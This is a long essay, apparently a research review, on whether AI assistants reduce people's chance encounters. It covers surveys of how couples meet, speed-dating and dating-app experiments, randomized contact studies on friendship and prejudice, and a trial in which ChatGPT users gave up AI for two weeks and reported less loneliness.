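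An assistant's effect on its user's circle of acquaintances also depends on how often a brief exchange leads to a lasting acquaintance. Suppose a woman has 500 brief exchanges with strangers a year and one in 250 leads to a lasting acquaintance, so she gains two a year. If an assistant removes a fifth of the exchanges at random, she makes four fewer acquaintances over ten years. If one exchange in 25 had led to an acquaintance, she would make 40 fewer. None of the studies of brief exchanges measured this rate.

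An assistant would also remove some kinds of exchanges more than others. Research on assigned seats shows that people who see each other repeatedly are more likely to become friends. The woman might lose 100 exchanges with people she would never have seen again and still have as many acquaintances as before. If the assistant instead has her prescriptions delivered, she loses only a dozen exchanges a year, but all of them might have been with the same pharmacist.

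## How couples meet

A spouse is the clearest example of the rare large gain in the filter model. Most people can say how they met their spouse, and sociologists' surveys of thousands of them give a rough idea of how many relationships begin in ways that an AI assistant might affect. Dating sites and apps, which have filtered possible partners since the 1990s, also show how well people choose when they start from a list of criteria.

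### What American couples report

*Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) draws on two national surveys, both named How Couples Meet and Stay Together. In 2009 and 2017, different samples of American adults wrote about how and where they first met their partner. In 2017, people without a partner wrote about their most recent one. The researchers sorted about 5,500 stories from heterosexual couples by how the couple met and in what year.

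| How the couple met | Met in 1995 | Met in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 2% | 39% |
| In a bar or restaurant | 19% | 27% |
| Through friends | 33% | 20% |
| Through or as coworkers | 19% | 11% |
| Through family | 15% | 7% |
| In primary or secondary school | 10% | 5% |
| In college | 9% | 4% |
| In church | 7% | 4% |
| Through or as neighbours | 8% | 3% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a story can fit several categories. If a friend forwarded someone's dating profile, for example, the couple met both online and through a friend.

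Meeting online overtook meeting through friends in about 2013. Introductions by friends fell the most, so online dating seems to have replaced them more than it replaced chance meetings. Of the couples in the 2017 survey who had met online, 89% had no previous connection, and only 4% had been brought together by a third person. Friends who no longer make introductions have lost a role in an online dater's life, but the dater can still see them as often as before.

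The data may exaggerate the change for two reasons. People wrote shorter answers in 2017 than in 2009, averaging 37 words compared with 67, and may have left out a friend who helped. In Quartz's *Around 40% of US couples now first meet online*, Thomas recalls that people used to invent stories to avoid admitting they had met online, so the early figures may be too low. Neither problem could plausibly explain a rise from 2% to 39%.

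More recent figures are less reliable. The researchers interviewed the 2017 participants again in 2020 and 2022, but 1,722 people, about half the original sample, took part in 2022 (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023, *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017 (HCMST 2017)*). Daily Citizen's *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows* cites this project for its figure of more than 50% meeting online in 2021. Only about 43 of the relationships in the 2022 wave were less than a year old, and a share based on so few couples has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Many people were also still avoiding bars in 2021.

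Other surveys confirm that online dating is common but don't establish exactly what share of couples meet that way. The polling firm SSRS (2026) found that 37% of American adults had used a dating site or app, and half of those users, or about 18% of all adults, had been in a committed relationship with someone they met there. According to Global Dating Insights' *Dating Apps Account for Over a Quarter of U.S. Marriages in 2025*, 27% of couples who married in 2025 and used one wedding-planning platform had met online.

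People in Britain are still most likely to have met their partner through work or mutual friends. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,882 Britons in July and found that one in nine relationships began on a dating app, and about one in five among people in their thirties. The overall figure is low partly because almost half of current relationships began more than 20 years ago. In an earlier YouGov survey of 18 markets, the share of people who had met their latest partner through an app or website ranged from 5% in India to 15% in the Nordic countries.

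### Bars and chance

Meetings in bars and restaurants declined after 1995 if couples who first made contact online are excluded. The table shows an increase after 2010, but Rosenfeld and colleagues found that all of it came from couples who had made contact online and then met for a drink. A couple who matched on Tinder and first met in a wine bar may count under both headings.

The American categories record where two people met and who introduced them, but not whether either expected to meet anyone, so they don't measure chance. A man who meets his girlfriend at a bar is in the same category whether he went there to find one or to get out of the rain.

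In an older British survey, YouGov's *How do Brits find love*, one in five people aged 50 to 64 had met their partner by chance while out and about, compared with one in twenty aged 20 to 29. Some of that gap may reflect age rather than change over time, because many people in their twenties were recently students and met partners at school or university. Global Dating Insights' *YouGov* (2026) reports that meeting in passing is also much rarer among younger people in the July 2026 survey. However, respondents decide for themselves what counts as chance, so a couple who met at a friend's party could reasonably answer either way.

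### How many couples an assistant could affect

Of the heterosexual American couples who met in 2017, 61% did not meet online. An assistant that books plumbers and screens calls could have prevented far fewer couples from meeting, because the 61% includes people who met in school, at church or at a family wedding, and the assistant would not have affected most of those meetings.

Counting only meetings in public places and between neighbours gives a tighter limit. In 1995, when hardly anyone met online, 19% of couples met in a bar or restaurant. Meetings there without prior online contact later declined, so their share in 2017 was probably below 19%. Adding the 3% who met through or as neighbours gives at most about 22%. Including colleagues would raise this to about a third, although most of them would still meet at work.

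The nine categories leave out some meetings that happen during errands or travel. FlowingData's *How People Meet Their Partners* (2019) uses finer categories from the 2017 survey, including couples who met in public, on vacation, on a business trip or while one was a customer. Meeting as a customer was more common than meeting at church, but all four were less common than meeting online, which accounted for just under 10% of all existing couples, regardless of when they met.

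These numbers and the British figures for chance suggest that perhaps 5 to 25% of couples met in a way that an assistant might affect. Most of those meetings would still happen. People go to bars because they want to, and an assistant might even suggest the bar. But a pharmacist and a regular customer who married would not have met if the customer's prescriptions had come by post.

### Whether people find someone else

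If an assistant keeps two people from meeting, each may still find another partner, so the number of missed meetings is not the number of people left single. As an invented example, suppose 15% of couples meet in ways that an assistant could affect, and assistants prevent a fifth of those meetings. Then 3% of couples never form. If nine in ten of the people involved find another partner, only 0.3% of those who would have had a partner end up without one. Those who do find someone else spend extra months or years single, and the new partner may suit them better or worse.

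Surveys of how couples met can't show how often people who lose one way of meeting a partner find another, because they count only relationships that formed. If half as many couples formed next year, with each way of meeting down by half, the percentages would stay the same.

*Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession* (Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that the share of American adults who were single rose from 18.9% in 2017 to 24.3% in the spring of 2022. Relationships formed in the previous 12 months fell by about two-fifths, from 5.5% of all relationships to 3.2%. The increase in singleness came mainly from fewer new relationships, rather than from breakups or deaths. By spring 2022, bars and offices had reopened, and dating apps had been available throughout the pandemic, but people had not made up for the meetings they had missed.

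Assistants would probably do much less damage than the pandemic did, because they leave the other ways of meeting open. During the pandemic, people were wary of meeting anyone, even people they had found online. One 25-year-old man told the researchers he could meet someone online but couldn't take it further because of COVID. Students also seem to have adapted better than other adults. *Hooking up, dating, and romantic relationship formation in college, 2019–2024* (Kuperberg et al.) found that American college students met partners online more often at the height of the pandemic, and that they formed relationships at a roughly steady rate apart from a brief rise in 2022–2023.

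People who rarely meet possible partners would have the most trouble replacing a missed meeting. In 2017, 84% of single American adults had met nobody new for dating, romance or sex in the past year. Many of them were older or content to be single, but the Institute for Family Studies' *State of Our Unions 2026* (2026) also finds that most unmarried Americans aged 22 to 35 are not dating much, although 86% expect to marry. For someone who meets a possible partner once every three years, one missed meeting could mean three more years alone.

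### Whether stated criteria pick good partners

A filter for partners would be worth its drawbacks if people knew what they wanted. In 2008, the psychologists Eastwick and Finkel tested this with 163 students who went on a series of four-minute speed dates. Beforehand, the students rated how much they cared about qualities such as looks and earning prospects, but these ratings did not predict whom they liked. Students who had said looks mattered a great deal were no more drawn to good-looking partners than those who had said looks mattered little.

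Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, gave the problem to a computer. They had data from two groups of speed daters, about 350 students in all, who had answered more than 100 questions about their traits and preferences. One person's attraction to another can be split into four parts:

- Attraction of *i* to *j* = average + *aᵢ* + *pⱼ* + *rᵢⱼ*

Here *aᵢ* is how much more person *i* likes people in general than the average person does, *pⱼ* is how much more others like person *j* than they like the average person, and *rᵢⱼ* is the remaining liking, which is specific to that pair. Suppose the average rating is 5 out of 10, Anna usually gives ratings one point above average, and Ben usually receives ratings half a point above average. If Anna gives Ben an 8, then 1.5 points are specific to the two of them.

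The machine-learning models predicted 4 to 18% of the variation in how choosy people were and 7 to 27% in how popular they were. They could not predict attraction specific to a particular pair. A matchmaker needs that prediction most, because without it the software can only recommend the same popular people to everyone.

The experiment used short questionnaires, 2017 software and four-minute dates. A modern AI system with access to the messages of millions of users might do better. Attraction can also take much longer to develop than a speed date allows. According to the Survey Center on American Life's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Dating Statistics* (2026), half of young American women in relationships were friends with their partner before they became a couple, compared with 20% of older women.

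Later work found that stated preferences do help somewhat in predicting whom people like. In *A worldwide test of the predictive validity of ideal partner preference matching*, Eastwick and colleagues (2025) studied 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how much they wanted each of 35 traits and how well those traits described a partner or someone they might date. The better the person matched the participant's ideals, the more positively the participant felt about them, with a correlation of 0.19. Much of this correlation arose because almost everyone wants a kind, intelligent partner. It fell to 0.11 after the researchers accounted for such shared preferences. An assistant that ranked candidates by its user's own preferences would therefore do slightly better than one that gave everyone the same ranking.

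These studies provide little evidence about requirements that can end a relationship if they aren't met, such as agreement on whether to have children. In the SSRS survey, 51% of people who had used online dating called similar family values very important, while only 9% said the same about a partner earning as much as they did. A four-minute date cannot show whether two people will later fight about religion. Filtering by a few such requirements may be sensible even if filtering by height or occupation is useless.

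If nobody can predict who will get on, a random stranger is no more likely to suit a user than a candidate the filter picks. A useless criterion does harm by excluding people, and the harm depends on how many are left. Suppose one person in 200 would suit a user, and an irrelevant criterion excludes 80% of candidates. In a city with 10,000 candidates, about ten suitable people remain. In a small town with 300 candidates, the chance that at least one suitable person remains falls from 78% to 26%.

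### Whether couples who met online are less happy

Kowal and colleagues (2025) compared people in 50 countries who had met their partner online with people who had met offline. The main result, quoted in Daily Citizen's *New Study* (published by the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family), was that those who met online were less satisfied with their relationships and felt less intense love, with effects "ranging from small to medium". The Institute for Family Studies' *Couples Around the World Who Met in Real Life Are Happier* lists intimacy, passion and commitment among the differences.

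Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium. If satisfaction follows a bell curve and the difference is 0.2, there is a 56% chance that a randomly chosen person who met their partner offline is more satisfied than one who met online, and a 44% chance of the reverse. The first figure would be 50% with no difference and 64% with a medium one.

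The differences remained after Kowal and colleagues controlled for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and relationship length. But they could not randomly assign how people met. People may go online because they are shy, recently divorced or new to a town, and any of these could affect a relationship later. Those who met offline may have been friends for years before they became a couple. The study also compared only people in existing relationships, so it missed couples who had separated.

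Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, report that how American couples met did not affect the quality of their relationship or their chance of breaking up, and that couples who met online married sooner. The surveys cover only one country, but the researchers followed some of the couples over time and could count those who separated.

Kowal and colleagues suggest that couples who meet online may have less in common, that having many options may be a problem, and that people can misrepresent themselves more easily in a profile. None of these explanations attributes happier relationships to meeting by chance. Most people who meet offline do so through friends, work or school, which also select who meets whom. Some offline meetings are strictly filtered, as when a mother introduces her daughter to a colleague's son. The comparison therefore doesn't show that unplanned meetings lead to happier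 relationships than planned ones.

### Who gains from filtered meeting

Large dating sites help most when suitable partners are scarce. About 65% of same-sex couples who met in 2017 met online, compared with 39% of heterosexual couples. In the SSRS survey, 63% of LGBTQIA+ adults had used online dating, compared with 34% of other adults. A gay man in a village may know of no other single gay man nearby, and asking around could expose him to gossip or worse. Suitable partners are also scarce for a widow of 70 or someone who wants a partner from a small religious minority. Filters help all of these people find partners they would almost never meet by chance.

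Online dating can also make a first approach safer. A woman who receives a crude message can block the sender before he knows where she lives, which is harder to do with a man at a bar. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that much of this advantage disappears once two people meet in person. Privacy is another reason to avoid matchmaking by friends or family, since some people don't want them to know whom they find attractive.

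Friends and family also tend to introduce people who resemble one another. Thomas, in *Online Exogamy Reconsidered*, found that American couples who met online were more likely to differ in race, religion and whether they had a college degree, though they were closer in age. Nearly nine in ten online couples had no previous connection, so they can also bridge separate social circles in Granovetter's sense. A filter can therefore introduce someone to a wider variety of people than the encounters it replaces, provided that its criteria don't reproduce the divisions of the user's neighbourhood.

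### AI matchmaking and an experiment with looser criteria

Dating apps have begun to add the kind of AI that general assistants use. In September 2025, Meta gave Facebook Dating an assistant that lets users describe the sort of person they want. It also added Meet Cute, which uses an algorithm to choose a surprise match for people who are tired of swiping. That year, Tinder tested Chemistry, a feature that learns about users from their answers to questions and, if they allow it, the photos on their phones.

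These tools rely on different information. When a user asks for a runner who works in technology, the tool selects candidates by stated preference, which the speed-dating studies found to be a poor guide. Chemistry may detect interests the user wouldn't have thought to mention. A surprise match widens the choice, but it differs from a chance encounter because both people have joined a dating service and know why the other is there.

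He, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *How to Design Serendipity for Burnout Mitigation*, tested looser criteria on a leading dating platform. They argue that ordinary recommendations sort people by social status, age and distance, and that this contributes to users' exhaustion. Their system relaxed such limits and also looked for compatibility in the answers people had written on their profiles. They randomly assigned some users to it and compared them with users of the existing system:

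| Outcome | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Profiles viewed | −5.2% |
| Match requests sent | −35.8% |
| Probability of a match | +29.4% |
| Positive emotion score | +38.5% |

Users considered a wider range of people but approached fewer of them, with a higher success rate. If the probability of a match means the chance that a request succeeds, the total number of matches fell by about 17%. Someone who used to send 100 requests and get ten matches would now send about 64, of which 12.9% would succeed, giving 8.3 matches.

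Fewer matches might still be an improvement if they are better or users are less worn out. The drop in requests also affects the people who would have received them. It may be welcome to a woman with 200 unread messages but not to a man who gets one request a month.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from relaxing the criteria, because the system also read people's answers more closely. That might have raised the success rate even with the old limits on age and distance. A match is only an agreement to start talking, and many never lead to a date.

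## What randomly assigned contact does

Unlike dating services, whose users have asked to meet somebody, schools, armies and researchers sometimes put people together without asking them, and some have done so at random.

Random assignment matters because people normally choose their company. If two students who sit together in September are friends by summer, sitting together may have made them friends, or they may have sat together because they already got on. Assigning the seats at random rules out the second explanation. Studies of prejudice have the same problem, since people who are already tolerant may be more likely to befriend someone of another religion.

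Random assignment is also closer to unchosen contact than the train experiments were, because the commuters could pick whom to talk to. Pupils whose seats are assigned at random can't choose who shares their desk, though they still decide whether to talk to each other.

### Seats and friendships

In *Becoming friends by chance*, Back, Schmukle and Egloff (2008) randomly assigned seats to 54 new students at a single introductory session. The students introduced themselves one by one at the front, and after each introduction the others rated how much they liked the speaker and wanted to know them better (PsyBlog, *Friendships Can Depend on Who You Meet First*). Sitting in neighbouring seats that day led to more intense friendships a year later, according to Science 2.0's *The randomness of friendship gets its own study*.

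Sitting next to each other for one session cannot by itself have sustained a friendship for a year. The students went on to study together, and those who had exchanged a few words on the first day presumably had someone to sit with on the second. The random seating helped some pairs get acquainted early, and their friendships developed through later meetings.

Rohrer, Keller and Elwert (2021), in *Proximity can induce diverse friendships*, tested much longer contact between children who already knew one another. They randomly seated about 3,000 pupils in 182 classrooms in rural Hungary, where two pupils share a desk, and teachers kept to the plan for five months in at least three core subjects. Each pupil then named up to five best friends in the class. Sharing a desk raised the chance that two pupils named each other from 15.3% to 22.3%, or about one extra friendship for every 14 desks.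 Even under the least favourable assumptions about pupils who had not answered, the increase was four percentage points.

| Pair sharing a desk | Increase in mutual friendships (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 7.0 |
| Two boys | 13.1 |
| Two girls | 9.3 |
| A boy and a girl | 2.3 |
| Similar in gender, ethnicity and grades | 11.7 |
| Dissimilar in gender, ethnicity and grades | 1.5 |

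Sharing a desk seems to have encouraged friendship about equally in every kind of pair, but similar pupils were already more likely to become friends. In the type of model the study used, an effect that raises one pair's chance of friendship from 30% to 40% raises another pair's chance from 2% to only about 4%. Random seating therefore produced some friendships between dissimilar pupils, but many more between similar ones. The result for pairs of Roma and non-Roma pupils was unclear.

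Neither experiment shows that random seating gives people more friends overall. Both compared pairs, and a Hungarian girl who named her deskmate may have left out another girl she would otherwise have named. The limit of five names makes this more likely. Sitting together may also have preserved some old friendships rather than started new ones. As with spouses, people who never meet may miss out on a particular friendship without ending up with fewer friends.

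### Contact across social lines

In 1954, the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice under certain conditions, which researchers usually list as equal standing, a shared goal, cooperation, and the support of the authorities.

In 2007, Delhi's government ordered 395 private schools to give a fifth of their places to children from poor households, free of charge. The order covered only new admissions, so at most schools the younger pupils had poor classmates and the older ones had none. Rao (2019), in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, studied more than 2,300 pupils in 17 schools, and used schools that were exempt or complied a year late to separate the effect of poor classmates from that of age. This is a natural experiment, somewhat weaker than a true one, because nobody assigned the rich pupils by lot. Some schools also assigned study partners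 by alphabetical order of first names, which is close to chance.

Among rich pupils without poor classmates, 24% gave up weekend afternoons to raise money for charity. Having poor classmates raised this by 13 percentage points. Rao also had rich pupils choose teammates for a relay race after everyone had run a sprint. Nearly a third chose a slower rich child over a faster poor one when the prize was 50 rupees, but only 6% did when it was 500 rupees. Averaged across the prizes, having had poor classmates reduced such choices by 12 points.

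Rich pupils with poor classmates shared more money with an anonymous poor pupil at another school, and asked for 19% less money to attend a play date with poor children. Having a poor study partner accounted for 70% of the increase in willingness to play, so working directly with a poor child seems to have mattered more than sharing a classroom with one. But the rich pupils did slightly worse in English, though not in Hindi or mathematics, and teachers reported that they swore more. Rao could not measure how the policy affected the poor pupils.

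Effects on adults have mostly stayed closer to the original setting. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) reviews such experiments, including one in which Lowe randomly assigned male cricketers in India to single-caste or mixed-caste teams. Men whose teammates all came from other castes picked about 50% more players from other castes for a future match. They also traded and made friends with men of other castes outside their team, but these effects were weaker and limited to people in the same village.

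For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) organised football leagues for Christians who had fled the Islamic State. A lottery decided whether each Christian team received three extra Muslim players or three extra Christian players. After two months, Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely than those on all-Christian teams to say they would sign up for a mixed team, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims.

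Mousa found no detectable change away from football. Players with Muslim teammates were no more likely to use a restaurant voucher in mostly Muslim Mosul, to come to a mixed dinner, or to give a dollar to a charity that served both Christians and Muslims rather than a Christian one. Some of these took more effort than voting, since the restaurant was 40 minutes away by car. But donating the dollar took no more effort than voting, and having Muslim teammates had no detectable effect on that either.

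Lowe pooled 41 experiments whose researchers had publicly registered their main outcomes beforehand. Contact improved relations by an average of 0.08 standard deviations (SD), equivalent to raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. In the few experiments that measured both, contact improved participants' relations with the people they met by 0.14 to 0.2 SD more than it improved their relations with those people's group as a whole.

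Earlier reviews gave larger averages. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* found only 27 randomised experiments that followed people for at least a day, with an average effect of 0.39 SD. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, puts the average at 0.29 SD across 61 papers on contact in person, but only 0.15 SD among those registered in advance. The lower figures are still above zero, and they are more credible because researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished.

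### Contact that fails or backfires

Lowe also drew lots to decide which cricket teams played each other. Playing alongside men from other castes led to friendlier behaviour, but playing against them did not, and may have made relations worse. Lowe calls these negative estimates imprecise, although Clochard counts the experiment among the few with a significant negative result. Competition was less harmful in Iraq, where matches between Christian and mixed teams led to no more yellow and red cards than other matches.

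Mousa cites four studies in which people became more prejudiced after physical exposure to another group without any conversation. These findings weaken the case for preserving silent contact, such as standing in a queue with strangers.

Long, friendly contact can also fail to produce lasting change. *Rearranging the Desk Chairs* tested whether random seating in Hungarian schools reduced discrimination against an ethnic minority. Lowe reports that sitting beside a classmate from another group for several hundred hours had no detectable effect on discrimination. In Afghanistan, locals spent over 300 hours learning a trade alongside migrants, and their attitudes to migrants did not change. Norwegian men who shared a room with women during eight weeks of military training held more egalitarian views at first, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

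In a 12-week support programme in Lebanon, Lebanese and Syrian youths in mixed classes became less prejudiced but were five points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The researchers suggest that they may have had enough contact by then. Clear harm is rare in these experiments. Only eight of the 209 results that Clochard collected were significantly negative. Unlike contact on a crowded bus, however, contact in experiments is organised by people who try to make it pleasant.

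The best-known failure was at the US Air Force Academy, where administrators had noticed that academically weak cadets did better in squadrons with stronger cadets (WBAA, 2014). In *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013) used records of earlier, randomly formed squadrons to work out which mix would help the weakest cadets most, then placed half of the new cadets in squadrons designed that way. The weakest cadets did worse than they would have otherwise. Carrell and colleagues found that cadets, who could still choose whom to study with, had avoided the peers who were supposed to help them and gathered with others like themselves.

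### Repetition, shared aims, equal standing and exit

A few experiments varied one condition of contact at a time. In one, supporters of rival parties in Mexico worked in pairs on a ten-minute task. Some pairs learned that both partners' answers would count equally towards the reward, and others that only one partner's would. Both kinds of contact made people more tolerant immediately, but the effect lasted only when the partners had been equals. A customer and a cashier are not equals in this sense, since the cashier is at work and has to be polite.

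The cricket leagues support the idea that shared aims help, and so does an experiment in a factory in West Bengal. Some teams did assembly work that required constant coordination, while others did jobs that each person could do almost alone. Mixing Hindus and Muslims on a team reduced output and improved Hindus' attitudes to Muslims, but only in the coordinated work. Workers there had to sort out the difficulties together, which may have changed their minds. This is some of the best evidence that friction between people can be useful.

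Clochard, by contrast, finds that interventions with stronger common goals had smaller effects. But Clochard compares studies that differ in many other ways, so the experiments that varied the goal directly deserve more weight.

The effect of repeated contact is harder to judge. Neither Lowe nor Clochard finds that longer contact had larger effects across experiments, but an hour's talk and a year in a shared room differ in much more than length. In a more direct test, Hindus in India worked for six days with either the same Muslim or a different one each day. Those with a single partner formed more social and economic ties, while only those who met several Muslims changed their beliefs about Muslims as a group. Neither arrangement changed how the Hindus behaved towards the group. Seeing one pharmacist every month may therefore have different benefits from meeting a dozen strangers once.

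None of these experiments varied how easily people could leave. Pupils with assigned desks cannot move away from each other, and a footballer who leaves lets down the team, whereas a person in a queue can end a conversation by looking at a phone. Difficulty leaving may help pupils and players get through the awkward start that puts commuters off. But it also keeps a bullied child next to the bully, so it helps only when the contact is tolerable to begin with.

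### From a season to a minute

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Attending a single session together made two researchers 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which collects such trials, the effect was about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital or clinical area.

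In absolute terms, the chance that a pair would apply together rose from 0.16% to 0.28%, as Innovation Growth Lab also reports. A session of 20 people contains 190 pairs, so it would take four or five sessions to produce one extra joint application. That could be well worth an afternoon, but the scientists already worked at the same institution and wanted the same grant, and the effect was larger for pairs in the same specialism. An application is also only a first step towards a discovery. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) examine when sharing knowledge leads to producing it.

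Brief contact has done less to reduce prejudice unless the conversation was about prejudice. People rarely have such conversations in everyday encounters, such as waiting in a checkout line. In Florida, door-to-door canvassers, some of them transgender, talked with residents. Conversations that invited residents to see things from a transgender person's point of view increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 SD. In Lowe's reanalysis, talking to a transgender canvasser, whatever the subject, added about 0.1 SD at the first follow-up and had no detectable effect later.

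The results for friendship are similar. The Hungarian deskmates shared perhaps 150 lessons of 45 minutes, or 6,750 minutes, and this produced an extra 0.07 friendships per pair. If friendship grew in proportion to time, it would take almost 100,000 one-minute encounters to produce one. The growth is probably not proportional, because the first few minutes may matter much more than the rest, as they seem to have done for the students with random seats, although those students knew they would see one another again.

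The team and school experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about contact that lasts for months and that people cannot easily avoid. They provide little evidence about one-off encounters, such as a minute with a stranger in an airport queue. They are more relevant when a brief encounter is the first of many with the same person, such as a neighbour on the stairs or a parent at the kindergarten gate.

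### What society might lose

People tend to choose the company of others like themselves, so unchosen contact is one of the main ways that rich and poor people, or members of different religions, deal with each other. If assistants removed much of this contact, people might know less about other groups and trust them less, and people in a divided society might find it harder to agree.

The experiments show that adding well-organised contact usually improves relations a little, mostly with the people involved, but nobody has shown that removing casual contact worsens them. Even if it did, and a population lost all the benefit that Lowe measured, the share giving a tolerant answer would fall from 54% to 50%. Hardly anyone would notice such a small change in their neighbours, though it could decide a close vote. Silent exposure sometimes hardens attitudes, so losing some of it might even help.

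Contact could also matter more to a community than to the individuals in it, because people copy one another. In Nigeria, researchers worked with ten communities in which farmers and herders were in conflict. Mixed committees spent money on shared projects such as boreholes, and leaders received help with mediation. People in these communities, most of whom had taken no part, reported better attitudes and greater safety than people in five other communities. Fifteen communities is a small sample, and the boreholes or the mediation may have contributed more to the result than the contact did. In the Lebanese programme, by contrast, participants' parents mostly did not change.

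Contact across social lines can also take place online. In Lowe's review, the seven online experiments had effects about 0.25 SD larger than the others. In one, Democrats and Republicans who discussed the 2020 election by text felt less hostile to the other party three days later. Online effects may be larger because people find typing to an opponent less stressful, or because they are more willing to give online researchers the answers the researchers expect.

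Most of the contact with the strongest evidence behind it takes place in settings such as classrooms, sports teams and barracks. Assistants do not eliminate these settings, but they may influence who ends up in them. Few wealthy parents in Delhi would have asked for poor classmates, and some schools held off admitting them in the hope that a court would overturn the order. An assistant that chose a kindergarten by such parents' stated preferences might send their child to a school where every family was like their own. Besides the parents missing a chat in a corridor during the search, the child could miss years of contact with children from poorer homes. No study has yet tested whether assistants sort families in this way.

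## What studies of AI users have found

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested whether people see more of one another when they stop using AI. They randomly assigned 306 of 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day.

### Two weeks without AI

Participants had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, and be willing to give it up for $40 a week. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

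A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. It also checked participants' lists of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on their phones, for messages sent when they were supposed to have stopped using AI. The control group gave up AI for a day so that both groups would have similar expectations and reasons to stay in the study.

Participants answered questionnaires before and during the two weeks, as well as short daily surveys. Compared with the control group, the 14-day group changed as follows:

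| Outcome | Effect of stopping (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily social interactions | +0.15 | Yes |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly either.

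These effects are small. With a difference of 0.10 SD, a randomly chosen person from the 14-day group has a 53% chance of being less lonely than one from the control group, by the same calculation as for couples who met online. The estimate is also imprecise, as its p-value implies that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD.

The difference between the groups in daily interactions and time spent socialising grew over the two weeks. People may need a while to start asking others again, so a longer trial might show larger effects.

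When the assistants were taken away, people socialised more and worked about as long as before. If assistants had mainly saved people time that they then spent with friends, socialising should have fallen. Some users surely do spend the time they save with friends, but on average this did not make up for whatever contact they lost by using AI.

Two weeks after the trial, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had stopped for 14 days were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group, and now also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether the effect on loneliness had grown. The 14-day group reported using AI less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. Perhaps some people who had got used to asking a colleague kept doing so after they had ChatGPT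 back.

### Participants' own accounts

At the end of the two weeks, the 14-day group described in their own words how their social interactions had changed. They described little or no change in 42.3% of answers, an improvement in 41.5%, and a mixed or negative change in 8.8%. Zhao and colleagues do not give matching figures for the control group, some of whom might also have reported a better social life in early summer.

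In 7.7% of the answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes, and others had brainstormed with colleagues. If everyone who finished the study answered, 7.7% is about 20 people. The true number may be higher, because someone who asked a colleague one extra question might not have thought to mention it.

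Other answers suggest different explanations. In 9.2% of answers, people said they had more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices, and in 8.5% they said they felt more present or genuine in conversation. Giving up any absorbing app might have these effects. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which people who left social media also did more with others offline. A third group that gave up something else, such as watching videos, would have shown how much of the effect came from giving up AI.

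What an assistant could do about this depends on why people lose contact. A well-designed assistant might sometimes suggest asking a person if the cause is that people ask AI instead of each other, but if they spend too long at a screen, a faster assistant might be just as good.

### Doubts about the trial

Participants knew which group they were in, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. People who agree to give up AI for money may already suspect that it is bad for them and look for signs that they are better off without it. But if the participants who gave it up had wanted to please the researchers or justify their sacrifice, they would probably have reported better moods too, and they did not.

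The groups also dropped out at different rates. In the 14-day group, 85.9% completed the final questionnaire, compared with 74.3% of the control group, probably because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71. This could bias the result if the people who left the control group were becoming less lonely. To cancel the whole effect, the extra dropouts (about 12% of the control group) would need to have improved by about 0.85 SD more than those who stayed, which is unlikely. But an extra improvement of only about 0.1 SD would make the effect on loneliness statistically insignificant.

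Zhao and colleagues had originally planned a simpler analysis that compared only the first and last questionnaires. They ran a version that adjusted for dropouts and got estimates of similar size. They had chosen a sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, so the trial may exaggerate the smaller effect it found, as the coffee shop experiment may have done. But almost a fifth of those who finished the 14 days broke the rules at some point, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

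Heavier users did not benefit more than lighter ones, which is odd if AI was taking the place of people. But hours of use may be a poor measure of lost contact. An afternoon of writing code with ChatGPT may not replace any conversations, while ten quick questions might replace several. People with older accounts did benefit more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become a larger part of their routines.

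The researchers also looked at whether the extra contact explained the fall in loneliness. After a week, people who gave up AI spent more time socialising and were more satisfied with it, and both predicted lower loneliness at the end. This analysis was exploratory, and the study randomised only AI use, not socialising, so people who felt less lonely for another reason might also have gone out more.

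Finally, taking AI away from people who depend on it does not exactly reverse the effects of adopting it. An accountant who has used ChatGPT for spreadsheets for two years may have forgotten the formulas and need more help from colleagues than they did before ChatGPT. Those colleagues might happily answer questions for two weeks but lose patience after two months. The trial could therefore overstate how much contact these people lost when they took up AI. It could also understate the loss, because two weeks is too short to rebuild a friendship.

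A grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants. The researchers had chosen to study ChatGPT before they received the grant, and the findings are not flattering to the company.

### Whether workers would ask a colleague

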